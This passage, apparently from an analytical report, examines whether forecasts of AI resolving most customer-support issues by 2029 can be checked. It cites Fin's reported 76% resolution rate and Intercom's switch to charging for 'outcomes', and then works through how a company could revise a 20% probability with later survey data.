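The growth needed for very simple issues is probably higher than the table shows, because three of the six years have passed with no new figure. The forecast in the last row may soon appear to have come true. When Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy Intercom, by then renamed Fin, for about $3.6 billion, it cited examples of Fin's agents resolving 76% of support volume on average. The rise of nine points since March is three times what Fin's usual pace would produce, so the two figures may measure different things. Intercom also used to charge only for problems that Fin solved alone, but it now charges for "outcomes", which include cases that Fin prepares and then passes to an employee. A report in 2029 that AI had achieved 80% of outcomes would therefore not show whether Gartner's forecast was right.

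A company can revise the 20% probability before 2029. If the share for the ten most frequent categories is 25% now and the forecast is on course, the share should reach about 44% by the end of 2027. If a customer survey then finds it still near 25%, its odds (the share divided by the remainder) would have to grow by about 3.5 times a year to meet the forecast, and the probability should fall to a few percent.
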